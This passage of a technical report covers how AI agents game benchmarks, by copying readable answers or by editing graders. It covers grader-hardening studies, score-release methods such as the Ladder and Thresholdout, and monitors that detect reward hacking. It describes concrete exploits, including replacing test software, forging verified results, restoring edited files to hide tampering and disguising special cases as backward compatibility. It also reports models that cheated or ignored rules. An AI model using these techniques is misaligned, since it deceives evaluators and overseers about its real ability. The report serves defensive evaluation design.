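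| FrontierSWE | shared environment | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| NetArena | grader runs agent's text | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| AgentBench | grader runs agent's text | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 |

Before patching, read access and edit access both led to near-perfect scores. The closest comparison is NetArena, where an exploit passed 5,000 questions by tampering, and the answers to those questions were also in a public code repository. An agent that could reach the repository could have matched the exploit's score on those questions by copying the answers.

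WebArena is a less clear example of reading. The exploit opened a file of answers in the agent's browser, but some tasks needed more than a copied answer. Where a language model did the grading, BenchJack's stand-in for the agent also answered as the judge. An agent would therefore have passed fewer tasks by reading alone than the 812 that the exploit passed.

Terminal-Bench shows the advantage of edit access when the tests are hidden. Its harness copies the tests into the agent's environment only after the agent has finished working, so the agent can't prepare answers to them. BenchJack's exploit still passed every task by changing the software that runs the tests. MLE-bench also withholds its test answers, but the exploit could reconstruct them from the original contest data, which is public.

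Patching didn't work consistently better on one kind of flaw than on the other. On WebArena, moving the answers out of the browser's reach removed most of the problem. On MLE-bench, the patches removed the private answers from the agent's environment, but the agent could still download the public data and match it to the test items. The new exploit failed in only one contest, where a perfect score tied the gold medal threshold and the patched rule required beating it. An optimizer can't get more than a perfect score by copying the answers, but it could have recorded any result by editing the grader.

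The shared-environment flaws were hard to patch where the agent still controlled something the grader depended on. On Terminal-Bench, for example, the patched harness marked the test results with a secret code to show that they were genuine. The agent could still replace the program that produced the results, so the harness put the code on false results. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of whether a patch holds is whether the grader's evidence comes from a separate user account, process or container.

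On the four benchmarks with sounder designs, BenchJack could pass fewer than 10% of tasks after three rounds, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. The other benchmarks need larger changes. An evaluator can fix a shared environment by moving the grader elsewhere, without changing the test items. If the answers are public, isolation helps only if it also blocks access to their source, and the evaluator may have to replace the items.

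BenchJack shows that these exploits are possible, but Wang and colleagues note that they didn't test whether models use them in normal runs. Each exploit had to rely on information and actions available to a model, but the auditor had studied the benchmark's source code first, while a model under test would have to find the flaw itself.

Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 existing agent runs on 15 benchmarks. They found evidence of gaming in 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science and on 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, it raised them by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their definition of gaming covers both readable answers and editable graders, so this range doesn't separate the effects of read and edit access. It does show that real agents can gain most of the available score without the ability a benchmark is meant to measure.

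### How the two routes compare

The routes also leave different evidence. A special case stays in the submitted code, where a reader can find it. In Ghosh's study, an AI judge caught all 55 special-cased passes and flagged 5 of 202 honest ones, while fixed rules applied to the logs and files caught only 27. Special cases are harder to find in larger programs, and the judges that Zhong and colleagues tried missed many cheats on the bug-fixing tasks. The agents' own accounts can also expose cheating. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agent disclosed the special case in all 55 runs, but when Sonnet and Opus weren't asked, they mentioned it in none of 52 runs. Bobadilla and colleagues made their agents give a reason for every action, and those reasons revealed the cheat in 44 of 49 cheating runs.

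An edit to the evaluator may leave a changed file or a reported score that differs from a trusted one. If the agent restores the file afterwards, as Sonnet did, comparing the files from before and after the run will not reveal the edit.

| | Copying answers from readable tests | Editing the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached | The maximum, if every test is readable and some program could pass them all | The maximum, even if tests are unseen or contradictory, and any value at all if the score is a time |
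| Cost to the optimizer | One stored answer per test, plus the work of finding the answers if only the inputs are visible | Often one change for the whole test set, but finding a change that works may take skill |
| Effect on unseen tests | None, so the optimizer scores only what it can solve honestly | Raises the score on every test that the edited evaluator marks |
| Score on a clean evaluator | Unchanged on the same tests | Falls to what the submission earns honestly |
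| Traces left | Special cases in the submitted code, and file reads if the harness logs them | Changed files or a gap between reported and trusted scores, but sometimes only a log entry if the agent undoes the edit |

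## Choosing what to show, what to hide and how to report scores

An evaluator could prevent most gaming by showing the optimizer nothing and returning no score until the end. But honest agents use tests to find out what a task requires, developers use scores to decide what to try next, and outsiders use the grading code to find mistakes in it. The designer has to weigh the gaming each restriction would prevent against the legitimate uses it would block.

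### Which tests to show

Tests contain details that a task description often leaves out, such as the exact name of a function or what it should return for an empty file. An agent that can't see the tests can write a program that works and still fail because it chose a different name.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured part of this effect. Their benchmark gives agents 20 consecutive requests on one software project. In one experiment, agents received a project with all the earlier requests correctly completed and had to carry out the next one. The researchers ran this twice, first with the human developers' tests for the earlier requests included in the project, then without them. Agents never saw the tests for the request they were working on.

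Without the visible tests, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 93% to 95% of requests. The tests raised that rate by 4 to 5 percentage points and so prevented more than half of the failures. Cuadron and Gupta think the tests helped agents notice when a change broke something that used to work and learn names and conventions that the next request relied on.

Two other models took part in both runs, but technical problems make their success rates impossible to compare. The experiment also didn't cover hiding the tests for the current request, which probably hurts performance more. On ImpossibleBench, agents did worse on ordinary tasks when they couldn't see those tests.

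A designer can instead put the missing details in the task description, but this takes work. For the same benchmark, AI models wrote each description from the hidden tests. Three reviewing models from different families then judged whether a competent engineer could pass the tests using only the description. All three initially approved only 74.6% of the 6,688 descriptions, and most of the others needed rewriting.

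A reasonable compromise is to show at least one test for each required function and hide tests that use other inputs or combine several functions. The hidden tests should check only requirements stated in the description, because otherwise an honest agent fails for reasons it couldn't have known.

### A hidden set that decides the result

Evaluators can let the agent use the visible tests as a guide, but should decide the result on a hidden set. Kaggle does this with its private leaderboard. Blum and Hardt note that this protects only the final ranking, and the public leaderboard can still be wrong throughout the contest. Many AI benchmarks never close, so their public leaderboard is the only result anyone sees. For these benchmarks, the evaluator can keep a second hidden set and score each model on it once, when the developer releases the model.

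Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest holding back one more set. After a hidden set has confirmed a finding, researchers can use another set to estimate the figure they publish, because the first set also helped to select the finding. Each set held back leaves fewer items for the others. A score of 80% has a margin of error of 1.4 points on a single set of 3,000 items, but 2.5 points on each of three sets of 1,000.

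Hidden tests also have to be kept where the agent can't reach them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs that kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's machine. The password stopped agents from reading the tests but not from replacing them, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Cuadron and Gupta avoid this by copying the agent's finished code to a separate container and running the hidden tests there.

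### Whether to publish the grading code

Publishing grading code lets outsiders find errors that the developers of a secret benchmark would have to find themselves. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten open benchmarks and found that seven had graders that could misjudge a result and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or couldn't pass even with it. In the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks and beat one built on GPT-4o. Errors also lowered scores. OSWorld, a test of computer use, understated one agent's success on browser tasks by 28 points because the websites had changed.

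The case for secrecy is that optimizers can't study the parts of an evaluation that are hidden from them. To measure how much this matters, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three strong models to pass 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench without doing the work, with and without access to the grading code. They repeated the attacks after repairing the graders. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

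| Attacking model | Original grader, code hidden | Original grader, code visible | Repaired grader, code hidden | Repaired grader, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 82.4% | 7.8% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 99.3% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 83.3% | 8.2% | 40.2% |

These models were trying to cheat, so the rates show what is possible, not how often models cheat in practice. A weak grader was still easy to fool when its code was hidden. After the repairs, hiding the code made a bigger relative difference, with attackers who could see it succeeding about five or six times as often as those who couldn't. Hiding the code is therefore a useful addition to repairing the grader, but not a substitute for it.

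Cuadron and Gupta argue for the opposite policy. They published their hidden tests, their grader and the record of every run, and they encourage other benchmark developers to publish hidden tests too. Anyone can now check their results, but future models may train on the tests. They found that three Claude models could already reproduce, almost word for word, 14% to 19% of a sample of code changes from the projects, although this didn't measurably help the models on the benchmark.

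A designer can publish the grading code with retired items to run it on, keep the current items private, and give independent auditors access to everything. Even when the code is public, the evaluator should keep it out of the agent's environment during a run. A model may have seen the code in training, but it is less likely to remember the details than to find them in a file it can read.

### Showing only scores that beat the best so far

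Returned scores also reveal information about hidden tests, and the number of bits they reveal limits how much gaming can inflate a later score. An evaluator can return fewer bits and still respond to every submission.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method, keeps a record of the best score it has shown. The organiser first chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and then follows the same procedure for each submission:

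1. Score the submission on the hidden items.
2. If the score beats the best one shown so far by more than the step, show it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. It becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the old best again.

With a one-point step, the displayed score can change only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions there are. Blum and Hardt use this to prove a guarantee that holds for any strategy. If the organiser chooses a suitable step, the gap between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far grows no faster than

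(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden items. When the organiser shows every score, the error can grow as √(k/n). No method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log k/n).

The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 10,000 items, 1,000 submissions and a five-point step, the formula limits the error to about 16 points at 95% confidence. That is worse than the 10 points an optimizer would gain by majority voting with ordinary scores. After a million submissions, however, the limit rises only to 19 points, while majority voting with ordinary scores would have recovered the whole answer key.

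The Ladder resists majority voting much better than it guarantees. Nearly all random answer sheets on 10,000 yes-or-no questions score between 49% and 51%. Once a Ladder with a one-point step shows 51%, a sheet has to exceed 52% to change the displayed score, and only about three in 100,000 do. After 1,000 sheets, the optimizer would typically have seen about two different scores, so it would have almost nothing to combine. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 labels, the displayed score rose no more than luck would explain.

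A fixed step also hides small, real improvements, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the margin automatically. A new submission must beat the current best by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two. On 10,000 items, the margin is 0.2 points for two models that differ in correctness on 4% of the items, and 0.7 points for two random answer sheets. When Blum and Hardt applied this version to the photo-quality contest on Kaggle, the top ten barely changed.

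The Ladder keeps a separate record for each team, so it fails if one team uses many accounts, as Baidu did on ImageNet. An organiser who can't verify identities can keep one record for each place on the leaderboard instead.

### Answering from the training data where possible

Thresholdout, from Dwork and colleagues, suits a developer who wants to know whether a model has overfitted. It uses a training set that the developer can read and a holdout set that only the evaluator can. The evaluator chooses a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget, and handles each model as follows:

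1. Calculate the model's accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, return the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout accuracy with noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The evaluator also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't find the exact point at which the answer changes.

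Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the holdout's size, provided the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants in the proof are so large that guaranteeing an error below five points for 1,000 questions and a budget of ten would require about 69 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend the proof's settings for direct use.

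With more practical settings, Thresholdout worked well in a simulation. The data had 10,000 variables, none of them related to the labels, so no model could do better than 50% on new data. An analyst checked each variable against both a training set and a holdout of 10,000 examples, kept those that seemed to predict the label in both, and combined 500 of them into a model. The model scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout. When the analyst used Thresholdout with a threshold of four points, the model's holdout accuracy stayed close to 50%. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables were related to the labels, and the analyst still found a good model.

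### Both methods on the same five submissions

Suppose a developer submits five models in turn. The Ladder uses a one-point step. Thresholdout uses a threshold of four points and a budget of two, and for simplicity its threshold has no noise.

| Submission | Training accuracy | Holdout accuracy | Ladder shows | Thresholdout returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 70.2% | 70% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 73.0% | 70.9% | 70% | 73.0% |
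| 3 | 74.5% | 72.6% | 73% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 82.0% | 73.4% | 73% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 76.0% | 74.8% | 75% | 76.0% |

Model 2 is slightly better than model 1 on the holdout, but the gain is smaller than the Ladder's step, so the Ladder doesn't show it. Model 4 has overfitted the training data by more than eight points. The Ladder shows no change there either, so the developer can't distinguish a small gain from severe overfitting. Thresholdout returns model 4's holdout accuracy with half a point of noise, which exposes the overfitting and uses up half the budget. Its other answers are up to 2.1 points too high, which the threshold allows.

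A large neural network may fit its training data almost perfectly. Nearly every model would then exceed the threshold, and the budget would soon run out. Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate can replace the training accuracy, so the evaluator could use the score on a second dataset that the developer is allowed to read.

The Ladder reveals the most when a submission improves, Thresholdout when a submission overfits, and Nakkiran and Błasiok's pass-or-fail scheme when a submission passes. A designer should choose the method whose revealing event will be rare. An agent that tries many wild ideas will overfit often and improve rarely, so the Ladder suits it better than Thresholdout.

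### Submission caps, rounding and delayed results

Most leaderboards use simpler limits. A cap on submissions limits any attack, but lowering the cap reduces the attacker's gain slowly, because the gain from majority voting grows with the square root of the number of scores. In a 90-day contest with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, five submissions a day would allow a gain of about 11 points, and one a day would still allow five. A cap also restricts honest developers, and attackers can get around it with extra accounts.

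Rounding to whole percentage points hides the effect of changing a single answer, but majority voting still works.

Holding back every score until a contest closes prevents any use of the feedback, including legitimate use. Releasing exact scores in batches doesn't stop an optimizer that fixes its answer sheets in advance, but the evaluator can score each batch on different items. With 10,000 items split into ten sets of 1,000, and 100 submissions in each batch, the scores of all 1,000 submissions would be within 7.3 points of the truth with 95% confidence. This guarantee is stronger than the Ladder's for the same number of items and submissions. But each score depends on fewer items, and scores from different batches aren't directly comparable.

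Honest agents can make good use of very coarse feedback. When Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models on sequences of 20 requests without telling them their results, the models completed 51% of the sequences on average. This rose to 59% when the researchers sent a bare message that a request had failed and allowed one repair. More detailed feedback helped more. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message.

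An evaluator can also add some noise to pass-or-fail answers without much harm to honest work. When the researchers rejected one correct submission in ten at random, the share of sequences that two GPT models completed fell by at most two percentage points.

### Replacing items over time

Limiting feedback slows a test's loss of value but doesn't restore value already lost, so developers need to replace items that have leaked or been used to produce many scores. Zhu and colleagues include a private test set and regular updates in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of good practices for benchmark developers. In their assessments of SWE-Lancer and Cybench, they record no plan for updates.

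New items are hard to produce. Cuadron and Gupta collected 25,519 code changes that passed their automatic tests, but only 4,404 remained after they checked the descriptions and environments and kept only unbroken runs of 20.

Replacement also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a designer replaces a quarter of a 1,000-item test with items that are ten points harder, every model's score will fall by about 2.5 points. Even if the average difficulty stays the same, chance differences between items could move a score of 80% by about 1.8 points, or 3.5 points if the whole test is replaced.

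The usual way to make scores comparable between an old and a new version of a test is to run a few reference models on both and adjust for the difference in their scores. This fails if a reference model memorised the old items, since its score will drop even when the new ones are no harder. The best reference is a model whose training ended before the old items appeared. Its weights should also be public, because companies withdraw their older models.

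The designer should make these changes in numbered versions and keep everything in the test fixed between versions. OSWorld wasn't fixed in this way because it relied on live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks.

### Repairing weak graders

Hiding a grader's code or returning fewer scores doesn't fix the gaps in the grader. The checklist suggests ways for designers to find them before an optimizer does, such as running an agent that does nothing, which would have exposed the problem in τ-bench, and looking for strange patterns in trial runs. If agents fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

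Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. The grader counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, without checking that the database had run it. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. Another flaw let agents pass by contacting a server directly when they were supposed to make the website contact it, and fixing that lowered success rates by 10 points.

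Zeng and colleagues automated the search for ways to cheat. They first moved grading to a separate sandbox that receives only the files the agent was supposed to produce. One AI model that could see the grading code then tried to cheat, and a second model fixed any gap the first one found, for up to 15 rounds.

A repair can also make a grader reject honest work, so each one had to pass three checks. A reviewer had to confirm that the repair hadn't removed a real requirement, known honest solutions still had to pass, and a fresh agent had to solve the task from the original instructions. In one case, the third check caught a repair that accepted all 11 known solutions but would have discarded a file that a new honest solution needed.

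GPT-5.6 Luna, which repaired Terminal Bench, was weaker than the models that later attacked the repairs. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, which could read the grading code during its attacks.

| Treatment of the grader | Attacks that succeeded | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate sandbox only | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Sandbox and one repair, with checks | 83.3% | 93.8% |
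| Sandbox and up to 15 rounds, with checks | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Sandbox and up to 15 rounds, without checks | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| Sandbox and up to 15 rounds, with checks, but the in-house attacker can't read the grader | 91.2% | 93.8% |

The sandbox alone made little difference to an attacker who could read the grader, but it cut the success rate of published exploits from 95.4% to 18.3%. This is consistent with BenchJack, where isolation made patches last. Isolation stops the agent from editing the grader, so the remaining attacks have to exploit what the grader fails to check.

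The last row shows that the designer's own attacker needs to read the grader, even if optimizers never will. Without that access, the attacker missed most of the gaps that Opus 5 later used.

Even after 15 rounds of this method, Opus 5 fooled the visible graders in most attempts. The checks also didn't always protect honest work. On SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

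AI models that repair evaluations can game them too. Cuadron and Gupta used GPT-5.6 to fix software environments that had failed an acceptance test. Some of its repairs faked test results or treated the hidden tests as special cases. The acceptance test ran inside the environments it was certifying, a weakness that separate grading removes. The researchers discarded 32 environments and rebuilt the test.

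### What to report with a score

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks against their reporting standards, and none met them all. They recommend reporting statistical uncertainty, the results of a trivial agent and, where possible, human results. They also want developers to estimate how much any known flaw could change the scores, because a reader can't correct for a flaw described only in words.

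For a test that an optimizer could game, the evaluator should also report which parts of the test the optimizer could read, how many scores it received and in what form, and which version of the items it faced. The number of scores matters because 85% is much stronger evidence of ability after one scored submission than after 500. The evaluator should also show scores on the visible and hidden items side by side.

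### Recommended settings for three cases

| | Public leaderboard | Reinforcement learning on code | Research agent with a validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the optimizer can read | Sample items that never count | Task description and a few example tests | Training data |
| Score feedback | Ladder with the automatic margin | Reward for every attempt, from hidden tests | Whether the model beat the best so far |
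| What decides the result | Second hidden set, scored once per released model | Tasks that never supplied a reward | Test set, scored once at the end |
| Grading code | Public, with retired items | Outside the agent's environment | Outside the agent's environment |
| Upkeep | New items in yearly versions, with reference models | New attacks and repairs as the model improves | New validation set for each project |

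On a public leaderboard, the optimizers are organisations that compete for rank and may submit for years. The organiser should verify who they are, because the Ladder depends on it, and set a modest cap on submissions. Publishing the grader is worth the risk here, because its readers may be the only people able to find its mistakes, but the organiser should first run a private round of attacks and repairs. If the organiser can't run that round, it is safer to show the code only to auditors.

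In reinforcement learning, the developer can't limit feedback, because the model learns from the reward for each attempt. Over many attempts, the model may also find gaps in the grader even if it can't read the grader's code, so most of the effort should go into the grader. The grader should run in a separate sandbox and use hidden inputs, so that code fitted to the example tests gets no reward. The checks on honest solutions matter even more here than on a leaderboard, because a grader that rejects good work trains the model to avoid it. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tried their repaired graders in training, so nobody knows how long the repairs would last there.

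Choosing what to show is easiest with a research agent. The agents that Bertran and colleagues tested needed only one bit of feedback per model, so the evaluator loses little by withholding the exact score. The agent shouldn't calculate the score itself or be able to open the validation examples, and the evaluator should keep separate data for the final choice, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues did. Telling the agent not to look for the labels is easy, but some models in Dreadnode's tests ignored such rules, so the evaluator should keep the labels on another machine.

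## Detecting gaming when the evaluator is untouched

Changed files and a lower score on a clean evaluator are signs of tampering. An optimizer that only reads the answers leaves neither sign, since copied answers score just as well on a clean evaluator.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a task that involved grouping messy billing records by customer. One agent wrote a program that matched the records. Another found the task's public repository, downloaded the correct groupings and converted them to the required format. An isolated, untouched grader gave both runs full marks. A correct answer file looks the same however the agent produced it, so evidence of gaming has to come from fresh tests, access logs, the submitted code or the transcript of the run.

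### How large a drop on fresh tests has to be

A submission that relies on copied answers should do worse on fresh tests. Suppose it scores 90% on 200 visible items and 80% on 200 fresh ones. Both scores depend partly on which items happened to be in the set, so the difference has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.035.

The ten-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors. If the two sets were equally hard and the optimizer had gained nothing from seeing the first, a gap this large in either direction would occur about once in 200 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 17 points, so the evaluator can be fairly sure that a gap exists but not of its size.

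Smaller gaps take many more items. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.15)/0.05² ≈ 680 items.

With 200 items in each set, the evaluator would detect the five-point drop only about a third of the time. Writing more fresh items only partly helps, because the score on the visible set is uncertain too. With only 200 visible items, the evaluator would still miss the drop at least a third of the time, even with an unlimited number of fresh ones. Detecting a drop from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800 items in each set.

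These figures assume that items pass or fail independently. Ten tests of the same program tend to pass or fail together, so 200 tests spread over 20 programs may provide little more evidence than 20 independent items.

Blatant copying is much easier to detect. The prime-counting lookup table fails nearly every fresh input, so ten are enough to expose it. Evaluators need the larger samples when an optimizer copied only some of the answers, was trained on part of the test or tuned its work to the visible items.

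Fresh tests also miss submissions that exploit a gap in the grading code, like the program that printed every number. They don't show why a score fell either, and most of the failures Zhao and colleagues found on held-out tests weren't deliberate. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar problem with a different measure. The researchers trained models against graders with deliberate weaknesses and compared the rewards with those from a secure grader. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that passed because the weak grader had too few tests.

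### Why held-out tests added little on EvilGenie

Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors: held-out tests, a language model that judged the submitted code, and a check for changes to the test files. People then reviewed the submissions that any detector flagged.

The three commercial agents produced 14 submissions that passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. The reviewers classified seven as reward hacking and three as heuristic solutions. The other four were honest attempts that each failed only one held-out test. Three were too slow, and one missed an edge case.

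The held-out tests also missed about half of the hacks, because those submissions either passed both sets of tests or failed the visible ones, which left no gap between visible and held-out results to detect.

The language model judge, GPT-5, did better, missing two of the 12 hacks by Codex and Claude Code and raising three false alarms on the other 296 submissions. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge saw the problem statement and the code but not the tests, so code written to satisfy the faulty test may have looked like an honest mistake. An evaluator can avoid this by showing the judge the tests.

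The file check couldn't detect copied answers, because copying doesn't change a file. Most of its alarms came from cases where Gemini wrote a correct program, passed the test, and then deleted the test script, apparently to tidy up.

Held-out tests added little here partly because the judge's task was easy. Contest solutions are short, and a table of answers stands out in a single file. Gabor and colleagues still suggest using held-out tests as a first filter, which takes little compute and leaves the judge fewer submissions to read. The filter would miss hacks that fail the visible tests, but an evaluator investigating a high score can ignore most of those.

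### Logs of what the agent opened

A log of file and network access can show whether an agent had the answers, even if nothing in its submission does. The harness should keep this log, and it needs to cover every program the agent starts. Atinafu and Cohen's log may not have done so.

Zheng and colleagues tested a system that combines records kept by the evaluation software with AI models that examine unclear events. The system was meant to detect whether an agent had exploited a weakness in the task, not just whether a weakness existed. It classified 126 of 144 runs, 121 of them (96%) correctly. It flagged 50 of the 60 runs that contained an exploit. Among 50 honest runs on tasks with a weakness, it wrongly flagged three and left ten unclassified.

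A model that saw only the task, the transcript and the score was right 36% of the time. Calling every run honest would have been right 58% of the time on this mix of runs, so the 36% is weak evidence of what a good transcript monitor can do.

An access log doesn't show whether a file contains the answers to a task. The billing task allowed internet access, so an evaluator could recognise the shortcut only by knowing that the downloaded files contained the answers.

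A log of the agent's session also misses anything its submission reads later. In another run, an agent had to write a program to check whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. The submitted program stored the visible examples and could look up the expected verdict in the grading program that called it. Because that lookup would happen during grading, the session log showed only ordinary edits to the agent's own files. The system flagged the run only because one of its models read the submitted code.

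Answers that a model remembers from training leave no trace in an access log either, and finding them requires contamination tests.

### Answer files that honest work doesn't need

An evaluator can make an access log easier to interpret by planting an answer file that an honest agent has no need to open. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with text games such as Wordle and Sudoku. They gave each agent a simulated file system with the solution hidden among ordinary files, and their software flagged any agent that opened it, without needing a human or AI judge.

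The researchers tested 12 models on 13 of these games, in sessions of three games each. On average, the models opened the solution in 12.7% of sessions. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 56.3%, o3 in 29.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.8%, while GPT-5.4 and two other models never did.

A model that ignores the planted file may still take other shortcuts. GPT-5.4 exploited bugs deliberately included in the games' code in 28% of sessions where they were available, although a model can sometimes trigger a bug by accident.

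Opening the file doesn't prove that an agent is cheating. The instructions required agents to follow the rules of the game but didn't forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. Repetition is stronger evidence. In sessions of ten Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

An evaluator can plant a recognisable value to find out whether an agent used what it read. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends canary tokens, which are hidden random values that an honest solver has no reason to see. If one appears in the agent's output, the agent has read something it wasn't supposed to reach. The evaluator could also plant a wrong answer. There are 1,229 primes up to 10,000, so if a planted file gave 1,237 and the agent submitted the same number, it almost certainly copied it.

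EleutherAI proposes planting whole problems that are easy to game, to see whether a model begins to exploit them during training. It has not yet reported how well this works.

Planted files are useful only for future runs. They also measure how readily a model uses answers it finds, not how much of an existing score came from reading answers.

### Models that review transcripts

Every pass on *ImpossibleBench* is a cheat, so its transcripts are a convenient test for monitors. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read transcripts of 193 passing runs from the single-function tasks and 2,371 from the bug fixes. The cheats included edited tests and special cases.

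The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the single-function tasks. On the bug fixes, which involve large software projects, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. The agent gave plausible engineering reasons for some of the cheats they missed. In one, the task was to stop relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent wrote code that gave the outdated name priority and described it as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation. Comparing the code with the task description would have shown that the code did the opposite of what was required.

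Gaming by reading may be harder for monitors to recognise than tampering. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six models to classify 5,021 responses from public datasets as hacking or honest. The four strongest models with complete results correctly classified 98% to 100% of the tampering examples, but 79% to 92% of the examples of "evaluation gaming", a category that includes hard-coded answers and extracted answer keys but also some edited tests. The tampering examples appear to come from a single number puzzle, so the difference may be partly due to that puzzle being easy to judge.

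The same four models were also less accurate on the two datasets of long tool-use transcripts (76% to 83%) than on the others (88% to 96%).

Stronger monitors also miss a lot when transcripts are very long. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models as monitors on 169 transcripts from AI research tasks. Each transcript contained at least one hack, and the monitor had to name the commands involved. The median transcript was over a million characters long and had 264 commands, only one of which was part of a hack.

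| Monitor | Hacking commands found | Named commands that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder | 65% | 68% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 37% |

Finding the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so a monitor might correctly flag a hacked transcript more often than these figures suggest. Every transcript contained a hack, so the study can't show how often the monitors would flag an honest run. In 128 of the transcripts, another model had inserted the hack into an honest run, and naturally occurring hacks may be easier or harder to find.

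Monitors also do better when they can see the agent's reasoning. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a GPT-5.4 monitor set to flag 5% of honest runs caught 82% of hacks when it read the full transcript, but 44% when it saw only the agent's actions and their results. An evaluator who can't obtain a commercial model's reasoning should therefore expect to miss more hacks.

### When honest work looks like gaming

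If few runs involve gaming, even an accurate monitor can raise more false alarms than real ones. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's finding that GPT-5 hacked in 18 of 789 runs. They also report that METR's monitor missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. A monitor with those error rates would flag about 15 hacks and 35 honest runs among the 789 runs, so about seven in ten of its alarms would be false.

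Honest failures are easy to mistake for gaming. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) gave an agent a set of delivery orders to check. The agent's visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could inflate the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking orders complete without checking them. But an honest agent that recorded the wrong quantities could also score higher than it deserved.

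Of 60 runs, 14 contained an attempt to game the score and 35 were honest failures. The table shows how different monitors judged the same runs.

| Monitor | Gaming attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for two specific tricks | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to consider the effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to consider the effect on the score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
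| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the instructions to the small Llama model only exchanged missed hacks for false alarms. Gemini, a more capable model, made fewer errors overall. The fixed rules did best because they targeted exactly these two tricks.

Neither the rules nor Gemini flagged a trick that nobody had described to them, in which the agent added irrelevant orders to its list and completed those. In 25 scripted examples, Gemini usually mentioned the extra orders in its explanation but never called them manipulation, so a person who read the explanations could have caught the trick.

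To determine whether an action had inflated the score, Kezendirane undid the action and recalculated the score. If an agent completes three of six orders and drops the other three from the list, restoring them lowers its score from 100% to 50%. An honest agent's score stays the same because there is nothing to undo.

When an agent has read the tests, as honest agents also do, evaluators can remove everything specific to the tests from its program and score it again. If they delete the lookup table from the prime counter, its score on the ten visible tests falls to zero. If a program keeps its score, reading the tests probably did no harm.

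Memorised code can also be legitimate. Many prime-counting programs look almost identical because they use the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding primes. A judge might flag one as copied, but the method works for any n, and fresh inputs would confirm this. Fresh inputs are less informative if a model has memorised the fix for a particular bug, because that fix will pass those too. The evaluator needs new bugs to test whether the model can fix ones it hasn't seen.

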